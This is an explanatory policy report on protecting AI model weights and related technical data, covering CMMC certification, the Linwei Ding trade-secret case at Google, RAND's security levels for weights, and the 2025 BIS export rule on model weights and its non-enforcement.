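A CMMC security assessment can also reveal export problems. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that third-party assessors had been uncovering ITAR and EAR violations that the companies did not know about. This is plausible, because an assessor asks where the controlled data is and who can open it, and the answer may include a foreign administrator or a server abroad. However, CMMC does not require assessors to check whether an export licence covers each foreign person with access, so this benefit is informal.

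### What a certificate shows and what it costs

A Level 2 certificate shows that an outside assessor found the requirements met in a defined part of the company's systems at the time of the assessment. That part can be small. The Cyber AB, for example, put its own CUI in a separate cloud environment to limit what it had to secure. A contractor that does the same can hold a valid certificate while the rest of its network has serious weaknesses. The certified part can also change after the assessment. The Cyber AB described how a new cloud service or piece of software can alter the boundary or give intruders an unmonitored way in.

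Fuentes and colleagues cite the department's estimate of about $105,000 for a third-party assessment. Meeting the standard costs more, an estimated $148,200 in the first year for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted a total of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment, or nearly $40,000 per employee.

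Over-marking raises suppliers' costs. If a customer marks a whole package of documents as CUI when only a few pages need protection, the supplier has to secure every system that handles the package. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the hearing that suppliers cannot just redact an engineering drawing, because it would then lack details they need to make the part.

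About 2,000 contractors have obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, according to the Cyber AB. That is about 1 per cent of the roughly 200,000 companies that GAO estimates are in the defence industry. Many of the others handle no CUI and would never need a certificate, so the share is higher among companies that do need one. The supply of assessors was also a concern before the suspension. GAO found in March 2026 that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms and expected capacity to be sufficient by the end of 2028.

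### Why the standard fits a training cluster badly

A leading AI developer could easily afford these sums, but it would have difficulty applying the standard, which is written for something like a contractor's office network, where people open drawings on laptops and send them by e-mail. No assessor has published a comparison with a training cluster, so the one below is inferred from the text of SP 800-171.

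The standard protects data in storage and in transmission, but it does not require a company to keep data encrypted while a processor is using it. During training, the weights are in use for weeks or months across thousands of chips. The standard also lets a company protect data in transmission physically instead of encrypting it, so a developer could leave the traffic between its chips unencrypted inside a locked building and still comply. An intruder who gained control of machines in the cluster might then be able to read the weights as they moved.

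Staff at AI companies also need a different kind of access from staff at defence contractors. A machinist needs to view one drawing and has no reason to run his own software on the server that stores it, while researchers at an AI company write new code every day and run it directly on the model. The standard requires the company to give each user only the access needed for the job, but many researchers need access to the weights to do their work.

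SP 800-171 requires companies to monitor and control traffic at the edge of their networks, but none of its 110 requirements caps the volume of data that may leave. Such a cap would do little to protect a drawing of a few megabytes, but it could make stealing model weights very slow because the files are so large.

Some of the requirements would help in an AI training cluster as well as a machine shop, since an attacker with an administrator's stolen password is equally dangerous in both. The Cyber AB rated multi-factor authentication as the most valuable control in its own experience, followed by narrow access rights, logging and prompt software updates. Prompt updates are harder in a cluster, though, because installing one may interrupt an expensive training run.

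### The case for checking a modest standard

CMMC's defenders argue that a modest standard with real checks protects more data than a strict one that nobody verifies. The Cyber AB told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification", and that self-assessment had failed even under the threat of the False Claims Act. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest, since it exists to accredit the assessors, but MORSECORP's scores support its argument. The company's score for itself differed by 246 points from an assessor's score against the same requirements. The assessor corrected that error using the existing standard, and a stricter standard would not have corrected it without an outside check.

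The critics' strongest reply is that small companies pay a great deal for a result that may be out of date within months. The Cyber AB itself complained that the paperwork took far more effort than its security value justified, and that it had written some documents mainly to match the wording assessors looked for. An assessment with less paperwork and more testing of the most important controls would answer part of this criticism without returning to self-assessment.

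The Cyber AB also considered government inspection, but rejected it because the department could not build a team large enough to inspect its whole supply chain. That objection is much weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.

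## 2022 to 2024: the first AI theft cases and a scale for securing weights

Google is one of the few companies that train the most advanced models. By 2022 it already used multi-factor authentication, restricted access and logging, the controls that the Cyber AB later ranked highest. Even so, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres for almost a year, and Google discovered this only about 19 months after he began. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. Later that year RAND published a scale for judging how well a developer protects its model weights.

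### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He helped to improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips many developers use to train their models. Google authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware and software.

Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The government later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

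Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered the Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that Google designs, along with the machines and software built around it. Two covered Google's GPU systems, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covered model weights, though the files could have helped a company build the hardware and software for training a model.

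In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu e-mailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent most of that winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

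### Which controls missed the copying

Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. They did not explain exactly why, but a new PDF made from pasted text probably lacks the file name and labels that monitoring software might use to recognise the original. The table compares the controls that prosecutors described with what Ding did.

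| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required it could open the sensitive files | Ding's work required it |
| Two-factor log-ins and device checks | He used his own account and his work laptop |
| Monitoring and logging of certain data transfers | Nobody at Google acted on the uploads while they were going on |
| An alert when an employee's log-in and door badge were in different places | A colleague scanned his badge in the United States while he was in China |
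| Limits on network access from China | He still managed to upload files from there in December 2023 |
| A contract barring conflicting outside work | He did not disclose his two companies |

Google first detected a different upload, which Ding made from China to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him six days later, he said he had wanted a record of his own work. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Prosecutors said he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means after he signed the statement.

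Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google apparently had not searched those logs when it first caught him uploading files, about three weeks earlier. That delay mattered less for chip designs he had already copied than it would for weights an insider was about to take.

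### From 14 convictions to seven

Prosecutors first charged four counts of trade-secret theft, then replaced these in February 2025 with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Both offences cover stealing or copying a trade secret without authorisation. For economic espionage, the government must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft.

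A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of the seven espionage counts, because the charges covered copying up to April 2023 and the main evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 or later. Prosecutors had argued that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said at a hearing in June that they had not made that argument to the jury. He left the other seven convictions in place.

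In passages of the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The case is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence does. It is still good evidence of what an insider can take, and a state actor that recruited an engineer in the same job could have obtained the same files in the same way.

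On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

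On 19 October the State Department then imposed sanctions on five companies that were out of the court's reach: Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first applied that February, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The US government says MiraclePlus provided seed capital for a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

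### Why export law played no part

None of the 14 counts against Ding alleged an export violation. This is surprising given the involvement of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in February 2023 to combat illegal exports of sensitive technology (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). When prosecutors charged Ding, the deputy attorney general promised to pursue people who take such technology "for unlawful export", according to GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*. Prosecutors gave no reason in the indictment for leaving out export law, but the facts suggest several.

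Ding is a Chinese national, but he became a US permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He was therefore not a foreign person when he copied the files, and Google needed no export licence to show them to him. Google was in much the same position as the firm in the earlier table whose engineer had lawful access to a badly protected design, although that engineer's access required a licence.

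Uploading the files to a personal cloud account was not necessarily an export either, since the files had not left the country if the account's servers were in the United States. Ding could have violated export controls later by opening a controlled file in China or showing it to a colleague there, but prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that he had done so with the seven categories of secrets.

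An export charge would also have required more proof. Prosecutors would have had to show that particular files needed a licence for China, that those files had left the country or a foreign person had seen them, and that Ding had acted wilfully. The licence requirement might have been easier to prove for files about chip design than for files about managing a cluster. A trade-secret charge requires none of this, because the crime can be complete as soon as the employee makes the copy. Light export penalties are unlikely to explain the choice, since an export conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with at most 10 for each count of trade-secret theft.

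### Other insiders at technology companies

Prosecutors had charged insiders at chip and AI companies before they charged Ding. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets before he left and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty in May 2022 and received eight months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. According to the Department of Justice, Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme, and the judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had seen. Levandowski's case had no reported link to a foreign state.

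Courts can be much harsher when the secrets are military. The Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer who received 46 months for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect missile launches. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the three sentences for commercial secrets were all far below the 10-year maximum. Such sentences may deter an engineer who wants to keep living in California, but they would do little to deter one who plans to leave for good, and nothing to deter a foreign government's hacker who never enters the United States.

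### How RAND built its scale

Ding was one kind of attacker, and a developer has to decide how many other kinds it will try to stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues took up this question in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that followed a 2023 interim version. RAND wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for threats and defences, so that both would mean the same thing by a "secure" model.

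The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, they fall into nine categories. One is running unauthorised code on the developer's systems through either a known flaw the developer has not fixed or a "zero-day", a flaw that has no fix yet. Another is misusing existing credentials, such as an employee's password.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors, Nevo and colleagues next ranked attackers by "operational capacity", from opportunistic criminals who want money to state operations with large resources. They then estimated how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors would be for each of the five classes of attacker, which means up to 190 separate estimates.

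The five security levels follow from this ranking. The definitions below paraphrase *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), and the examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the system should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A student trying common passwords |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | A criminal scanning thousands of companies for unrepaired software |
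| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An engineer copying files that he is allowed to open |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence service running one of many routine operations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | The same service, once its government has decided that it must have this model |

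SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much the attacker wants the model. A developer could therefore need a higher level because its newest model has become more valuable to a foreign government, even if its own systems have not changed.

Ding would belong at SL3, but the scale measures the protection of weights, and he took technical data. A second RAND report extends the method to "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind a model, with five parallel levels and 44 attack vectors. It concludes that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A developer can keep weights on a few closely guarded machines, but it cannot confine what several hundred researchers know. The outlook in the report is better for the lower levels, where most leading developers might already be using the measures it describes.

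### What SL5 would require

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) summarised the requirements for SL5 from RAND's prepublication text. Staff could access the weights only from inside a SCIF, the kind of facility governments build for handling secret intelligence. The weights would be kept on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection. The developer would vet every hardware component that handles the weights and regularly pay skilled testers to try to steal them.

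Such a system conflicts with how developers earn money. Customers use a commercial model over the internet, so the developer has to connect at least one running copy of the weights to the outside world, even if only text can pass through the connection. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that RAND doubted whether current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. A developer could more easily meet the SL5 conditions for a model it has trained but not yet released.

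Hardware takes the longest to secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but to vet every component it would have to trace chips, memory and network equipment back through suppliers in several countries. It also cannot easily turn a working data centre into a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes special hardware for settings where confidential computing is not strong enough.

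There is also a good case that a developer would need its government's help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, cites US government standards for intelligence facilities, protected cabling and rooms that block radio signals. Government agencies have long experience applying these standards. Unlike a private company on its own, an intelligence agency can also check job applicants against secret records and may know how foreign services currently break into data centres.

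### A scale based on judgement

RAND's levels are expert judgements, not measurements. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each attack was and called their recommended security systems preliminary. Testing the upper levels properly would require a record of real attacks by the most capable states, including failed ones, which no intelligence service publishes.

The definition of SL5, the level at which a failure would do the most harm, also became much more cautious before publication. The draft quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* defined SL5 as a system that "can likely thwart" most high-priority attacks by the most capable states. The published definition describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart them.

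An SL rating is therefore harder to audit than a score under the defence standard. An assessor can confirm that an administrator's account needs a second factor to log in, but not that a building would withstand an intelligence service's best attempt. The assessor can check whether the developer has the recommended measures in place, but must rely on RAND's judgement that they are enough.

The scale is still useful because it makes a developer specify whom it is trying to keep out, which a general assurance that it takes security seriously does not. A company that claims to have reached SL3 implies that an employee in Ding's position should not be able to steal the weights, and an outsider can ask how the company would prevent it.

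### What the absence of known thefts shows

No public case tests these judgements directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. The Ding case is consistent with that finding because the secrets in it were designs and software rather than weights.

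The lack of any recorded theft of weights could mean that none has happened, that developers did not notice, or that they noticed and kept quiet. Google took 19 months to find copying that it could have found in its own logs. A company that discovers a theft may not want its customers and investors to know, and the EAR let it choose whether to disclose. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it discreetly. Prosecutions make some thefts public, mainly those where the police can identify and reach the thief.

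A rough calculation suggests that the lack of publicly known thefts of weights fits a few secret thefts much better than it fits dozens. If developers notice half of all thefts, and one in three of those becomes public, each theft has a one-in-six chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would then be about 58 per cent if there had been three thefts, and less than 3 per cent if there had been 20. Both rates are invented, and lower ones would leave room for more thefts.

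The absence of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model than that states have not. A criminal would probably try to sell, ransom or publish the model, and any of these would be likely to attract attention. A state could keep it on its own servers for years.

States may also have had less need to steal weights than RAND's scale implies. A government can lawfully download capable open models, or have engineers train a model to imitate a closed one using its outputs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues as saying that in some cases, "though not all", stolen weights would let someone use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. A state with too few advanced chips to run a stolen model might prefer files like those Ding took, which could help it build its own chips.

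## January 2025: the export rule that set security requirements for model weights

RAND's security levels are voluntary, but in January 2025 BIS made some similar measures a legal condition for keeping the weights of the most advanced closed models outside the United States. It took the conditions from a scheme for foreign data centres that it had started in October 2024 and was now expanding.

### The October 2024 data-centre authorisation

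By 2024, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates. BIS already ran a Validated End User programme, in which it vets a foreign company once and then lets exporters supply that company without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it opened the programme to data centres outside Country Group D:5, so operators that accepted security conditions could receive advanced chips through a faster process.

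The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, split this authorisation in two. The "universal" authorisation let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories build data centres almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside this allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

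Companies from most other countries could seek a "national" authorisation, which covered one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with the United States. BIS capped the computing power each company could install in a country, with the cap rising in steps until 2027. It set the caps to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

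One firm may own the chips in a data centre while another operates them and a third guards the building. BIS required the owner of the chips to apply for the authorisation. If a different company operated them, both companies needed it.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The AI Diffusion Rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights, or "parameters", of certain closed models. The letter E marks an entry for technical data, so BIS treated weights as technical data rather than software. This brought them within the deemed-export rules.

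BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A foreign developer can often find a model's general design in published research or work it out, but training its own weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS added that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to develop weapons.

The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model that used one trillion parameters for every fragment would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments.

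BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability. This is convenient because developers set a computing budget before training starts, so they know in advance whether the model will need a licence. BIS saw no point in a lower threshold because companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered models of their own.

However, training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. BIS itself noted that secret improvements in method had let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. A developer with good enough methods could therefore train a more capable model than its rivals, stay below 10^26 operations and send the weights abroad without a licence. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

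### The exemption for open weights and its side effect

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". As an example of the benefits, it cited small companies that build translation software on open models.

Someone who fine-tuned an open model and kept the result secret was also exempt if the extra training was small. The limit was the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best open model. The percentage would have set the limit once matching the best open model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations.

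A further note raised the threshold for closed models as open ones improved. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model on a range of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. Developers could use government guidance to determine whether their model was exempt, or ask BIS to classify it.

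Under the note, the open model could come from any country. If matching a new Chinese open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, US developers could have exported any closed model trained with less than that. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 might have had this effect if BIS had been enforcing the rule. The group of models BIS controlled would then have shrunk without BIS deciding to loosen the rule.

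### The worldwide licence and the allied exception

Developers needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including close allies, and to transfer them between holders within a foreign country. BIS argued that theft was possible even from a trustworthy company in a friendly country.

A licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered most of the transfers US developers were likely to make. Eligibility depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, were not on the list.

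The table applies the rule to some possible transfers of controlled weights by a US developer.

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Its own data centre in Norway | Exception, if the site met the security conditions |
| Another US company's data centre in Brazil | Exception, if the site met the security conditions |
| A Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
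| A Brazilian company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence needed, but BIS's policy was unclear |
| Any data centre in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A Brazilian customer who only uses the model over the internet | No new restriction |

The German case was unclear because BIS wrote in one passage that every application involving weights would face a presumption of denial, and in another that applications for destinations on the allied list would receive a presumption of approval. The subsidiary would be in an allied country but could not use the exception, so its chances of approval depended on which passage BIS followed.

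### Weights trained abroad on US chips

To stop developers from avoiding the licence requirement by training their models abroad, BIS added a new "foreign direct product" rule at 15 CFR 734.9(l). Rules of this kind extend US controls to goods that a foreign factory makes with controlled US equipment. BIS treated the data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. If a developer outside the United States trained a model on listed chips or servers that were subject to the EAR, and the model met the terms of ECCN 4E091, its weights also came under the EAR.

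A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in India, even if no American took part and the weights had never been in the United States. A French company sending its model to its own data centre in Spain would also have come under the EAR, but it could have used the exception. Fine-tuning such a model later on hardware outside the EAR would not have removed the model from the EAR's scope.

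A foreign company might also rent a US data centre to train its model and then download the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with "red flag" 28, a warning sign for cloud providers. It covered computing services that helped certain foreign companies train a model whose weights would fall under ECCN 4E091.

### Foreign employees

The rule covered deemed exports but exempted most of the people likely to see the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new section 742.6(a)(13) required no licence for deemed exports to employees of a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or an allied country. A Chinese engineer on a temporary visa at a US developer could therefore open the weights without a licence, although her employer might have needed one to show her a controlled chip design.

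The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered. If the US developer had shown the weights in California to a support contractor employed by an outsourcing firm headquartered in India, that would have required a licence. The exemption also left in place a separate anti-terrorism control on exports of these weights to Iran, Syria and North Korea. Showing them to an Iranian engineer employed by the same US developer might therefore still have required a licence.

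BIS addressed the risk from employees through the vetting rules in Supplement No. 10, which were based more on a person's past employers than on citizenship.

### Supplement No. 10: where the weights could be and who owned the site

Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR contained 19 numbered paragraphs. Companies with the data-centre authorisation had to comply with all of them, except a few that applied to only one type of holder. A developer using the licence exception for weights only had to ensure that the recipient met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which covered site security, security for AI systems and staff vetting. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with those three.

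Under paragraph 8, an authorised company could keep controlled weights at any site in the United States or an allied country. Elsewhere, the site's owner or operator, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in one of those countries, and the site had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. The company could not send weights to a D:5 country or Macau at all.

**Ownership (paragraph 13).** The company had to show that nobody in a D:5 country or Macau could control or influence it. The Bureau of Industry and Security borrowed this test from the rules for contractors that handle classified information. The Bureau added checks on the company's financial health, any record of unauthorised technology transfer, and counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners. Finances presumably mattered because a foreign state may find it easier to buy into or pressure a company in financial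 trouble.

Paragraph 3 also required the company to report investments from those places. A company listed on an allied stock exchange could leave out stakes below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $100 billion, a $1 million stake is 0.001 per cent. Few large listed companies could identify every shareholder that small, so full compliance might have been impossible in practice.

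### FedRAMP High and its assessors

Paragraph 14 set the general security standard by requiring the data centre to follow NIST SP 800-53 at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. NIST SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security controls from which NIST drew the 110 requirements for defence contractors. FedRAMP High is meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm, and is stricter than the FedRAMP Moderate level required of defence contractors' cloud providers.

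BIS added nine controls from the NIST catalogue, including attempts by testers to break into the building and a staffed centre that watches for attacks. It also required the following physical measures:

- compliance with three sections of the Defense Department's building criteria for SCIFs, the secure rooms in RAND's requirements for SL5;
- no windows in the core server areas;
- a guard patrol at all hours, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time;
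- procedures against the seizure of chips, and mechanisms to detect tampering.

BIS required companies to apply the highest security category to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as well as to weights, although ECCN 4E091 controlled only the weights. The requirement gave some protection to the algorithmic insights that RAND found harder to secure than weights.

Every year, a third-party assessor had to attest that the data centre met the NIST requirements. The assessor had to be a firm that the FedRAMP office recognised and that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High. The planned certification for defence contractors would have required an assessment only every three years.

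Paragraph 14 applied the attestation only to "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", which left out paragraph 15's limits on data leaving the system and most of the staff vetting in paragraph 18. A data centre could have had a clean attestation from an experienced assessor who had never looked at the measures BIS wrote specifically for model weights. BIS could have checked those measures itself, but an authorised company did not have to pay anyone else to do so.

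### Dedicated devices and limits on output

Paragraph 15 contained the measures specific to AI. Companies had to follow the National Security Agency's published advice on deploying AI systems and keep logs of how people used the model. They also had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used. Cloud providers often put several customers on one machine, and a flaw in the software that separates them might let one customer read another's data.

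The remaining requirements covered interfaces, meaning every direct or indirect route to the weights. An interface could be the service that customers use, an administrator's remote log-in or the link that copies a model to a backup site. The company had to work out how fast each interface needed to send data out, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate.

If an interface's permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined application programming interface (API), which accepts a few fixed kinds of request, such as a question for the model. The company also had to review that API and secure it against attempts to extract the model. A command line would not have qualified, because an administrator can use it to run almost any program.

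### Working out the six-month line

Supplement No. 10 contains no worked example, so the figures here are an independent calculation from its wording. The threshold rate is the size of the weight file divided by the number of seconds in six months (182.5 days, or about 15.8 million seconds). For a file of one terabyte (a trillion bytes), it is about 63 kilobytes a second.

Language models produce text in fragments called tokens, which average about four bytes each in English, so 63 kilobytes a second is roughly 16,000 tokens a second. An attacker who encoded data in the choice of each token could send only about two bytes per token, because a model typically chooses from a list of between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. At two bytes per token, 63 kilobytes a second is about 30,000 tokens a second.

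The threshold is higher for larger files. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, gives an idea of the range of sizes, although the rule would have exempted it as an open model.

| Size of the weight file | Line in kilobytes a second | Tokens a second, at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 63 | 16,000 |
| 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each) | 89 | 22,000 |
| 2.8 terabytes (at one byte each) | 178 | 44,000 |
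| 5.6 terabytes (at two bytes each) | 355 | 89,000 |

A developer that stored its model in a more compact format would therefore have faced a stricter limit. Researchers have reported compressing weights more than 16-fold, which would lower the limit for a one-terabyte file to about 4 kilobytes a second. The rule did not specify whether companies had to assume a thief would compress the file first.

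It was also unclear whether the rate applied to each user of an interface or to all its users combined. One customer receiving 50 tokens a second gets about 200 bytes a second and would need nearly 160 years to receive a terabyte. A thousand such customers together receive 50,000 tokens a second, well above the threshold. Counting the total seems the safer reading, since a state actor could open many accounts, and it would have placed little burden on developers because their customers already use a narrow API.

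The test would have changed more for staff. An administrator with a command line and a one-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours, nearly 2,000 times the permitted speed. The company could have given her either a command line capped at a few kilobytes a second, which is enough to read text on a screen, or a fast connection limited to a few fixed tasks. Many AI researchers work with a fast connection and the freedom to run any command, so this was probably the hardest requirement to adopt and also one of the most useful against an insider.

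The test had a gap because it applied to each interface separately. Ten interfaces capped at 60 kilobytes a second would all have passed, but an attacker who controlled all ten could have extracted the terabyte in 19 days. The duty to monitor every interface might have caught this if someone had added up the figures for all ten.

The limit would not have protected small files either. The roughly 14,000 pages that Ding took from Google would come to about 42 megabytes as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. He could have copied them in 11 minutes at 63 kilobytes a second.

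### Staff vetting, records and audits

Under paragraph 18, the company needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and stricter checks for people allowed in without an escort. It had to screen them against US sanctions lists. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country or Macau "should be excluded from consideration". Former employees of companies headquartered there needed extra vetting for any continuing ties.

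A Chinese citizen whose whole career had been in California could have passed these checks more easily than an American who had spent two years at a company in Shenzhen. Checking work history suits a security programme better than export law's usual test of citizenship and residence. But the rule was too broad in how it treated former public employees and, read literally, could have excluded someone who had once been a hospital clerk in Beijing.

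Checks when Ding was hired would not have revealed his ties to Chinese start-ups, because the first approached him three years after he joined Google. The paragraph also required a continuing programme to detect insider threats, which would have been more relevant to his case.

Paragraph 11 required authorised companies to keep records for five years, let BIS audit their records and facilities, and tell BIS whenever they had not met a requirement. This reporting duty was stricter than the EAR's usual approach, in which disclosure is voluntary. BIS could withdraw the authorisation from a company that did not cooperate. Developers that used only the licence exception for weights did not have to meet paragraph 11, so for them BIS would have relied on its ordinary powers to inspect exporters' records.

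### From non-enforcement to removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

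Formally ending the rule took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published plans for the final rule, BIS had planned to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in its mid-2026 review that the AI Diffusion Rule's text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

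Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a quick way to overturn them. The Commerce Department had not sent the announcement to Congress.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, GAO found that the promise not to enforce was a rule covered by the Act, so the department should have submitted it. The planned rescission was not yet open to review because the department had not taken the formal steps to carry it out. The decision did not restore enforcement.

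During those 18 months, the published regulations required a licence to send controlled weights abroad, but the agency that issued licences had said it would not enforce the requirement. A developer that exported weights without a licence was relying on a press release, and GAO had found a procedural fault in the policy behind it.

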